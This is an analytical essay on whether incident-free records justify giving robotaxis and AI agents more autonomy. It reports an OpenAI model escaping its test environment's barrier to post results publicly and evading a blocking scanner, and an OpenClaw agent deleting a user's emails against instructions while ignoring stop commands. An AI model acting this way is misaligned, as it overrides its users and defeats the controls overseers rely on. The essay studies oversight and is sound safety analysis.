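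Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, so it may have driven 271 million miles without causing a death. But that count of zero deaths can't be compared with a human rate that includes all fatal crashes. The human rate includes crashes in which someone else hit a sober, careful driver, and the Waymo figure would leave those out.

Comparing a fleet's at-fault fatal crashes with all the fatal crashes expected of human drivers makes the fleet's record look much stronger than it is. With six expected crashes, a count of zero looks like overwhelming evidence, since a fleet with the human rate would have only a 1 in 400 chance of achieving it. But if human drivers are at fault in half of their fatal crashes, the expected number of at-fault crashes is three, and the chance of having none is 5%. The evidence is still favorable, but it barely meets the usual standard. A fair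 comparison would also need the same people to judge fault in both groups, using the same rules.

Waymo's low rate of serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, unless its cars have a weakness in rare, fast crashes. That possibility matters more as Waymo moves onto freeways.

### Taking the record to new cities

Waymo justifies expansion by arguing that its cars already prevent injuries, so each additional mile they drive in place of a person prevents more. Waymo (2026) said in June that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to avoid one serious or fatal crash every eight days. It also argued that its results had remained consistent as it added airports and new areas. If Waymo is right, delaying expansion until the cars' effect on deaths is proven would lead to avoidable injuries.

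Critics reply that the record comes from limited conditions. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are likely quite a lot safer than people in most driving conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". Those places have mostly had mild weather, and Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles in a wider range of settings.

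Mild weather is a weak objection to the results so far, because Waymo and the IIHS both compare the cars with people driving in the same areas, who had mild weather too. It is a much stronger objection to applying those results elsewhere. In October 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and enlarged it in Nashville and Orlando, among other places (Waymo, 2026). None of those five cities is in its safety analysis. A few million miles of driving there could reveal a lot about the cities' common crashes.

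A record with no serious crashes may add little evidence of safety when the mileage is low. In June, Waymo reported no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, the newest city in the analysis. Human drivers there would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 30% chance of the same result. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles, where it expected 11 from human drivers. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of that result. Atlanta's data on ordinary injuries are more useful and show a clear reduction.

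Waymo says that it uses a separate safety process to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and uses these crash comparisons only afterwards, to check that process. In its view, good results build confidence that the same process will work in new areas. This is a better argument than assuming that Nashville's streets resemble Phoenix's, because a good process should reveal how they differ. But the evidence for it grows with the number of cities, not the number of miles driven. Five successes in five cities leave an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next city goes badly. Waymo knows far more about each city than that calculation includes, and its confidence has to come from that knowledge. The process also let through the faults with school buses and floods, which barely affected the crash rates.

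In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and the researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand. Outsiders might therefore take a long time to notice if Waymo's crash rate rose in a new city.

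### Mileage between permits

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A regulator can set a minimum mileage for each step. If a company had to drive 50,000 miles before applying for the next permit and had no collisions, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its collision rate of 60 per million miles, or about one every 17,000 miles. In Cruise's study, ride-hail drivers in San Francisco averaged one collision in fewer than 20,000 miles, so a perfect record over 50,000 miles would show only that the company's cars were at least roughly as good as those drivers at avoiding minor collisions.

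More serious outcomes require much longer distances:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 | 740,000 |
| Police-reported injury crash | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with a death | 0.022 | 136 million |

Raising the minimum to 500,000 miles would still not be enough for the first row of the table. A mileage requirement of this size can reveal a car that crashes very often, and it gives the regulator time to study near misses and interventions. At its June 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would drive the current minimum of 50,000 miles in about two hours.

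## Why agents are given more freedom after quiet use

Anyone who uses an AI agent can widen its scope by changing a setting, usually without being asked for the agent's record first, whereas a robotaxi company needs a permit to widen its service. How people make this decision is easiest to see with coding agents, because the companies that run them can observe when users stop checking.

### What users do as they gain experience

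Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking throughout about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The 99.9th percentile for how long the agent worked independently at a stretch rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

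Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic concludes that as people learn, they move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

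*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. But Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted, so it is unclear how far an agent's questions can replace a user's attention.

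Anthropic's study doesn't show whether the growing trust is warranted, because it doesn't compare how often things went badly wrong for users who checked and users who didn't. The experienced users are also the ones who stayed. If each session had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident bad enough to make the user give up the tool, 47% of users would reach 750 sessions, all without one. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, 93% would get that far, with the same clean record.

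Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Nearly all the Claude Code data come from programming, where people can test the results before using them. Some users may also have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken time to find the setting.

The company also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible. That is reassuring about most actions, but it means that experience with irreversible ones builds up slowly. At that rate, an agent would take about 80 irreversible actions in 10,000. If none went wrong, the upper bound on its failure rate for those actions would still be 3.7%.

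### Approvals that stop working

Some users may turn off permission prompts because they are tired of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the OpenClaw agent, quotes one who asked how to stop his computer from asking permission for things he had already told it to do. Such a user may give an agent more freedom without forming any view of its reliability.

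Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how little permission prompts achieve. Users approved 97% of them, though they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

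We would expect the fall from 17% to 5% if testers learned from each harmless prompt to assume the next would be harmless too, although boredom would have the same effect. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the ordinary approval condition did better, but still approved 96 of 238 actions (40%) that went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who used permission policies they had written themselves approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still produced a prompt. Having a policy may have made them less suspicious of the actions it didn't block.

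If reviewers stop only 13.6% of dangerous actions, a clean supervised record is nearly as informative about the unsupervised agent as a clean unsupervised record would be, provided that somebody would have discovered any incidents afterwards. The upper bound on the agent's rate of dangerous actions is only 16% higher. But the operator has been running an almost unsupervised agent while believing that the reviewers would stop its mistakes.

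### Why a run of good outcomes persuades

People can learn about a risk from a description or from experience. A drug's package insert describes the possible side effects, while someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually has only past experience to go on. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared these two kinds of choice in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In experiments, people who read the possible outcomes and their probabilities tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who have to learn the probabilities by sampling outcomes choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Hertwig and colleagues considered two explanations for this underweighting, that people rely on small samples and that they give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones.

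In a later demonstration, people faced a choice much like that of an agent's user. They chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds with feedback they came to favour the gamble. Five plays of the gamble contain no loss 77% of the time. Users likewise feel a small, certain burden each time they approve an agent's action, but most have never experienced the loss that approval is meant to prevent.

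Small samples can produce this effect even when everyone reasons well. Suppose 1,000 people each complete 200 runs with an agent whose incident rate is 1 in 1,000:

| Incidents seen by one user | Number of users | Rate in that user's own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | 0 |
| One | 164 | 1 in 200 |
| Two or more | 17 | 1 in 100 or higher |

Together, the users have seen about 200 incidents in 200,000 runs, which is the correct rate. But four out of five of them have seen none, so their own experience suggests that the agent never fails. These users are the most likely to remove its restrictions, although their agent is no safer than anyone else's. At this rate, each user has to complete about 693 runs before half of them have seen an incident.

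Researchers have disagreed about whether sampling error explains the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's suggestion that it does, since people who take small samples tend to meet rare events less often than the true probabilities would suggest. They argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The demonstration with the loss of 20 supports them, because people had read the odds before they began and still moved towards the gamble. (The gamble wasn't a mistake, since both options cost the same on average.)

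What would help with agents depends on why users give rare incidents too little weight. If sampling error is the only cause, suppliers could largely solve the problem by pooling their users' records and publishing the incident rate. If people discount rare events even when they know the odds, a published rate may stop influencing them after a few weeks without an incident, and a rule that users set beforehand would probably work better.

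The amount of experience can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. After six months, or about 520 hours, someone using it that much would feel they knew it very well. Even if they had seen no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate would still be one every 173 hours, or about every nine weeks.

### Near misses counted as successes

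Some runs are quiet only because luck or a backup kept a failure from doing harm. The shuttle officials who took comfort from eroded seals counted such failures as successes, and an agent's operator can easily do the same. Suppose a reliable agent attempts an unrequested mass deletion in 1 of every 10,000 runs, an unreliable one does so in 1 of every 500, and nine in ten attempts by either agent fail for technical reasons. If an operator first thinks the agent is equally likely to be either kind and then sees one failed attempt, they should become about 95% confident that it is unreliable, because an unreliable agent is 20 times as likely to produce a failed attempt.

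If an agent tries to delete data it should keep but fails, a log that records only whether data disappeared will show the run as a success. A run without a loss is very slightly more likely from a reliable agent than from an unreliable one, so the operator's confidence in the agent rises when it should have fallen sharply. Operators can avoid this mistake by reviewing failed attempts as well as losses, but somebody has to look for those attempts in runs that ended well.

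### Promotion after a set time

Some organisations have written rules that make a quiet record a condition for giving agents more freedom. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, has four levels named after human jobs. An Intern agent can only read and report. A Junior agent recommends actions, and a person approves each one. A Senior agent acts and then notifies people, and a Principal agent works independently within its domain. Each promotion requires a minimum period at the level below with no critical incidents.

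| Promotion | Minimum record | Upper bound on critical incidents from the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intern to Junior | 2 weeks | One every 4.7 days |
| Junior to Senior | 4 weeks, with more than 95% of recommendations accepted | One every 9 days |
| Senior to Principal | 8 weeks, with more than 99% accuracy | One every 19 days |

These bounds apply only to the work the agent was doing at the time, and the agent needs approval before it acts until it reaches the Senior level.

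Eight weeks is a short time to watch for critical incidents. An agent that causes one a year has an 86% chance of completing the period without an incident, and ruling out that rate would take three years. If a company ran 50 such agents, about 43 would qualify for promotion at the first attempt and would then cause about 43 critical incidents a year between them. An agent that causes one a month would have only a 16% chance of qualifying, so the rule filters out most agents that fail frequently.

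Under the framework, any significant incident also demotes a Principal agent. Suppose the agent returns to the Senior level, serves another eight weeks without an incident and is no safer than before. If its rate is *r* and the qualifying period is *T*, it spends an average of 1/*r* at the top before the next incident, and then needs an average of (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* to qualify again. Its share of time at the top is therefore

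(1/*r*) ÷ [1/*r* + (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*] = e^(−*rT*)

The share of time an agent would spend as a Principal is the same as its chance of qualifying at the first attempt. An agent with one incident a year would spend 86% of its time as a Principal, and an agent with one a month would spend 16%. Demotion is useful against repeated, recoverable mistakes, but it comes too late if the first incident causes irreversible damage.

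The acceptance threshold also lets an agent qualify without a clean record. The framework gives refund processing within limits as an example of Senior work, so the retailer could use it to decide whether to drop its approval step. At 20 requests a day, the agent would handle 560 in four weeks, and staff could reject 27 of them without disqualifying it. If all 27 were bad refunds, the retailer should expect about one bad refund a day once staff stop checking, which may be affordable with a $50 cap.

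A high acceptance rate may also reflect careless reviewing. If the retailer's staff approved every good proposal and rejected only 13.6% of bad ones, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, more than a third of the agent's proposals could be bad before acceptance fell to 95%. If they rejected only 5%, every proposal could be bad and the acceptance rate would still be 95%. Real reviewers would surely become suspicious long before that, but an agent can meet the threshold with many bad proposals when people approve by habit.

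The framework's time limits are minimums, and an agent must also pass security checks, demonstrate business value and get approval from named people. Promotion to Senior requires penetration testing, and promotion to Principal requires adversarial testing. A few hundred determined attempts to make an agent misbehave could easily reveal more than eight quiet weeks would. The Cloud Security Alliance also lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level. But its example is an unnamed healthcare IT team whose staff approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations unchanged. It doesn't say how many recommendations there were or whether anyone tested if the reviewers would notice bad ones.

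*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent whose approvals are a formality as having more autonomy than its official policy allows. It calls for evidence of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice incorrect proposals that testers plant and then intercept before any harm is done. The retailer could run such a test in an afternoon and use the result to estimate *c*, the share of incidents that its staff prevent.

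Some systems give agents more freedom automatically. In *Hedwig* (2026), an experimental system for coding agents, a simulated user who approved 95% of actions triggered a setting that reduced check-ins and skipped approval of low-risk plans. The system still stopped for warning signs such as changes to security-sensitive files, which limits the damage. For everything else, a user who clicks "approve" without reading will be asked less and less often. In *Trust score architecture*, poojithamarreddy proposes a longer period for software teams, making a trust score above 85% over 60 days one of the conditions for widening an agent's scope. Sixty days without an incident would still leave an upper bound on the incident rate of one every 20 days.

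Rules like these may become more common. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* proposed building the four levels into the organisation's wider system for governing agents.

### From a test inbox to a real one

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, informally gave an agent more freedom in this way in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, to sort a test inbox. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that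 it deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Her instruction not to act disappeared in the process. She wrote that she "got overconfident" because the method had worked on the test inbox for weeks. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) also reports this detail. Her explanation may be incomplete, since she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and still wondered whether she had missed some.

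The quiet weeks gave modest evidence that the agent usually waited for permission when the inbox was small. Thirty sessions without an unrequested deletion would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the rate of such deletions. Yue inferred that the agent would also wait when the inbox was large. If her explanation is right, the test inbox had never triggered compaction, so the record contained no relevant runs and put no limit on the failure rate for the large inbox.

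Because nothing went wrong for weeks, Yue also had no reason to check whether she could stop the agent from her phone. An emergency stop is not used while everything goes well, so it can be broken throughout an incident-free pilot. Yue could easily have tested for both problems by filling the test inbox with thousands of unimportant messages and trying to interrupt the agent halfway through. Withholding permission to delete would have been safer still, because it would have worked even if the agent lost an instruction.

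After the deletions, the agent said it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting, and that this would not happen again. A saved rule might survive compaction better than an instruction in the conversation. But the promise was only more text from the same model, and a few more weeks of use on a small inbox would not have tested it.

### Restoring a long-running model

OpenAI had much more information when it decided whether to restore internal access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) explains that the company had first given access to a limited group of staff and monitored how they used the model. OpenAI paused access after the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed. In one evaluation, the model was told to post results only to an internal channel,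 but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier around its test environment and then posted the results on a public website. In another case, it evaded a scanner meant to block its actions.

Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a barrier, so few of them seriously tested it. The absence of escapes was therefore weak evidence that the barrier was sound. A more persistent successor might test it in every run.

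OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed what it calls "a small set" of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and staff judged those that got through to be minor. On that basis, the company restored limited access.

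The replay supported only the claim that the safeguards worked better against kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had already seen, because it could not include failures the company had not yet encountered. If the set contained 15 independent cases and no serious action got through in any of them, the upper bound on the chance of a serious miss in a similar case would be 18%. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay, so some cases may have tested the safeguards less than others.

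In one of the supposedly minor cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. The result can reasonably be called minor, but the attempt deserves more weight than the result because the next command might not time out.

OpenAI added that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. If that means five weeks, the upper bound on their rate is one every 12 days at the same level of use. The statement also covers only circumventions that were observed and judged serious. The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which it had been slow to notice. The break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict the statement about internal use, but it is a reason to read "observed" carefully.

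OpenAI restored only limited access, and it relied on changes aimed at known failures, a test of those changes and continued monitoring. The quiet weeks came after the decision and were not its main justification. This is a much stronger case for restoring access than Yue's weeks with a test inbox. The case would be weaker if the company later cited the same quiet weeks to justify giving the model broader permissions or releasing it to the public.

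### Skill and better models

Users may be right to trust agents more over time. Models improve, and people who use them every day learn which tasks they handle well. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had just stopped paying attention, the success rate would probably not have doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, in which case too much caution also has drawbacks.

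This is good evidence about ordinary success, although the company used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded. It is much weaker evidence about rare harm. If a mistake happens once in 100 sessions, a user would see it seven or eight times over 750 sessions and could learn when to expect it. If it happens once in 10,000 sessions, the same user would have a 93% chance of never seeing it. Experience makes users better at handling common errors, but it can easily make them confident about errors they have never seen. A better model can also introduce new errors, as OpenAI's more persistent model did.

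Removing approval prompts can make an agent safer if something better replaces them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where testers refused 13.6%. The share that got through would fall from 86% to 11%. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode also submitted about 25% more code changes. Even if dangerous commands rose by the same proportion, far fewer would get through.

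Anthropic sells the product, and its evidence from real use is less conclusive than the experiment with planted commands. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment gave both the people and the automated check something dangerous to stop, so it provides evidence that a quiet record lacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

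Some users already make this distinction. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* describes a user who let an agent run an outgoing message campaign with one restriction, "nothing sends without a human". The user could learn from experience how well the agent chose recipients and wrote drafts, while keeping a check on sending, the one step that nobody could undo. The check would help only if the user kept reading the messages.

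## When a quiet period can support a limited expansion

An operator can keep a person involved in the one irreversible step and still expand everything else an agent does. But some evidence comes only from use, so at some point somebody has to let a system do something new without knowing how it will go. RAND's mileage study showed that road tests alone can't prove a self-driving car safe before launch, and Waymo (2025) notes that the industry has no agreed way to show that one is ready.

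### What waiting costs

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND study, compared deaths under a policy of selling automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths under policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The study modelled 500 scenarios for how the cars arrive, spread and improve (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*). In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*). In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

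Part of that benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road. The policy also assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the day they go on sale, which nobody could know from deaths alone. By the method in RAND's earlier mileage study, showing a 10% lower death rate with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles, or 245 years at the pace Waymo's fleet had reached in June 2026. A regulator who adopted the policy would have to act on weaker evidence and would sometimes admit cars less safe than human drivers.

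How much that matters depends on the size of the expected benefit. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a surgeon who sees a "public health imperative" to expand quickly, since more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in a single year. Suppose automated cars took over 1% of American driving, in which about 390 people a year now die. If the cars were 10% safer, delaying them for a year would mean 39 more deaths, and if they were 50% more dangerous, using them for a year would mean 195 more. Expansion would then save lives on average only if the chance that the cars were dangerous was below one in six. If the cars would prevent 80% of deaths should they prove safer, expansion would save lives on average even with a 60% chance that they were 50% more dangerous.

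A smaller expansion would teach the operator most of what it needs to know about ordinary crashes at a small fraction of the risk. A fleet a hundredth of that size would drive about 320 million miles a year and cause about two extra deaths if it were 50% more dangerous than human drivers. If it crashed as often as human drivers, it would have about 1,300 police-reported crashes, enough to measure its crash rate to within about 5%.

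But the people exposed to that risk have not agreed to it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, addressed San Francisco's transportation authority on the day California suspended Cruise's permits. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (2023), he called lower death rates an aspiration and said that nobody knew when the cars would be safer than people. Koopman and Widen argue that saving lives overall is only one of several conditions for acceptable safety, which also include not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently. A fleet that protected its passengers well but hit more pedestrians could save lives overall and still shift risk onto vulnerable people.

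### How far ahead a record reaches

After *n* separate quiet runs, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/*n*. The upper bound on the expected number of incidents in the next *m* runs is therefore

3*m*/*n*

| Length of the next stage | Upper bound on expected incidents | Chance of at least one at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record | 0.3 | 26% |
| A third of the record | 1 | 63% |
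| As long as the record | 3 | 95% |
| Ten times the record | 30 | Almost 100% |

An operator who doubles the total exposure accepts that the second half may bring three incidents on average. To keep that average to 0.3, the next stage can add only a tenth of all the exposure so far. Suppose an agent has handled 300 requests a month for ten months without an incident. Under that limit, it can handle 300 in month eleven, 330 in month twelve and 363 in month thirteen. After the first ten months, the limit therefore allows growth of 10% a month, which slightly more than triples the monthly volume each year.

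This is a cautious rule. An assessor with a uniform prior would put the chance of an incident at 50% over another period as long as the quiet record, but at only 9% over a stage a tenth as long.

### Growing in stages

An assessor with good prior reasons to trust a system can justify longer stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much longer. The assessor states one prior belief, the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause an incident. The method then gives the longest next stage that keeps the chance of an incident below a chosen limit, whatever the rest of the prior is.

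Suppose the record covers *T* runs and the next stage would cover *k* × *T*. If the system does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would still have got through the record quietly. At the same incident rate, it would get through both the record and the next stage with probability *x*^(*k*+1). So it would pass the first and fail in the second with probability *x* − *x*^(*k*+1). By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an incident in the next stage is

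(1 − *P*)(*x* − *x*^(*k*+1)) ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

The assessor doesn't know *x*, so they must use the value that makes an incident in the next stage most likely. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a barely faulty one will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies between them. If *P* is 90% and the next stage is three times as long as the record, the worst *x* is about 62%, which gives a 4.9% chance of an incident.

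| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Longest next stage with 95% confidence of no incident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the record |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | The same length |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 92% | 5 times |

The 3*m*/*n* limit bounds the expected number of incidents in a new stage of length *m* after an incident-free record of length *n*. If the stage is three times as long as the record, that number could be as high as nine, so nearly all the support for the extra length comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor with no prior confidence gets no guarantee for a stage of any length.

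A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure quickly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate in a restricted setting for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without an incident. With 92% prior confidence, they can operate for another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit, but a fleet that adds ten vehicles every month would reach it in about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, it takes about 15 months. Each month without an incident also lengthens the record and raises the limit.

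Few people could claim that a car that learned to drive from data has no dangerous fault, so Bishop and colleagues replace "no fault" with an incident rate that is negligible over a short period. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that a test period will pass without an accident. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Together they cover 130,000 km, which supports another 4.3 months with nine cars.

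### Koopman's objection

In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk abstract, Koopman rejects arguments of this kind for public roads. He argues that using early tests without a mishap to justify more tests exposes other road users to undue risk, and that assuming a system is "probably perfect" does not solve the problem. He makes the same criticism of companies that release updates in phases.

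The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions, and their strongest claims concern machines in mines and factories, where the task is simple and the operator can keep people away. Koopman does not oppose growing in stages as such. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) listed phased deployment among the promising approaches. They disagree over whether a quiet record can justify the next stage on a public road, and the answer depends mainly on two assumptions.

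One condition for a limited expansion is that the assessor can defend the prior. Suppose a company claims 90% confidence and begins a stage three times as long as its record, when the evidence supports only 50%. The worst-case chance of an incident is then about 30% instead of 5%. The mistake is hard to detect from the record. In the example with nine cars, a fleet that had one accident per million kilometres, 100 times the assumed limit, would have an 88% chance of completing the 130,000 km without one. During the first month there is no record, so the public depends entirely on the company's judgement.

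The other assumption is that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* notes that every software update, equipment change or new area can make past data less predictive. Strigini (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. He defends the calculation as a best-case check, because a claim that fails even when all the evidence counts is certainly too optimistic. That is a good use for the calculation, but it can only rule claims out, so it cannot justify moving to the next stage.

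Koopman's argument is therefore the stronger one for cars on public roads. But 90% confidence can be reasonable for a simple safeguard in a setting that rarely changes, and Bishop and colleagues' method gives a sensible pace for expansion there.

Koopman instead proposes building on the *safety case*, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. An operator makes specific predictions, widens the scope a little and checks whether the predictions hold. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) develops a version of this. According to the summary on the AutoSens website, a company can launch with less statistical confidence than traditional approaches would require if it has done sound engineering and accepts stricter monitoring of indicators afterwards.

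Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes something similar in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). It calculated the total risk from hardware, software and operations, started with a small fleet and compared the results with its calculation. After 3 million miles, it had "quite a high confidence" in its prediction. At the IIHS rates, human drivers would have had about 12 police-reported crashes and 0.07 fatal crashes over that distance. The comparison could therefore reveal a badly wrong prediction about ordinary crashes, but it would barely test a prediction about deaths.

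### Hours without failure

Engineers have long argued that a component is safe because it is *proven in use*, and some standards put numbers on the claim. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four *safety integrity levels*, each with a range of permitted failure rates. An annex offers guidance on how long existing software should have run without failure to qualify. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its figures:

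| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 340 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 340,000 |

This is the rule of three applied to the strict end of each range. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end and gets a tenth as many hours. For software that acts only on request, the annex counts requests instead of hours, and level 2 requires 3,000. The retailer's agent could reach that in five months, which shows that the number means little by itself.

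Ladkin considers the annex unhelpful because it gives non-experts too little information to apply the method properly. The method works only if past and future inputs follow the same distribution, someone has detected every failure, and nothing unnoticed in the surroundings affects the software. He describes a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. A long record gathered where GPS always worked would have contained no sign of this dependence.

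Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that software rarely has a constant chance of failure. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies would by then have run for a total of 35 million hours without a failure, more than the annex requires at level 2, and all of them would fail that day.

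Ladkin still thinks the statistics can work for software that returns to a known starting state after each use, as some protection systems in nuclear plants do. A refund agent comes fairly close if it handles each request in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that works for days in one session is different because its earlier work builds up in the session. That build-up caused the inbox agent's failure, since it lost its instruction when its session grew too long.

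Regulators also differ on what evidence to require. According to Bishop and colleagues, civil aviation authorities ask for good development practice instead of statistical proof that software has no design faults, while Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production as well as independent checks that include statistical tests.

### Engine shutdowns instead of crashes

When aviation regulators let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from an airport, they relied on operating records of events that happened often enough to measure. For decades, American airlines had to keep such aircraft within 60 minutes' flight of an adequate airport, in case an engine failed. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) reports that the limit rose to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 in 1988.

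Under the service-experience route in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the worldwide fleet of an aircraft with a particular engine must first complete 250,000 engine-hours. Its average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over 12 months then has to match the distance the manufacturer wants:

| Longest permitted diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns expected in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
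|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

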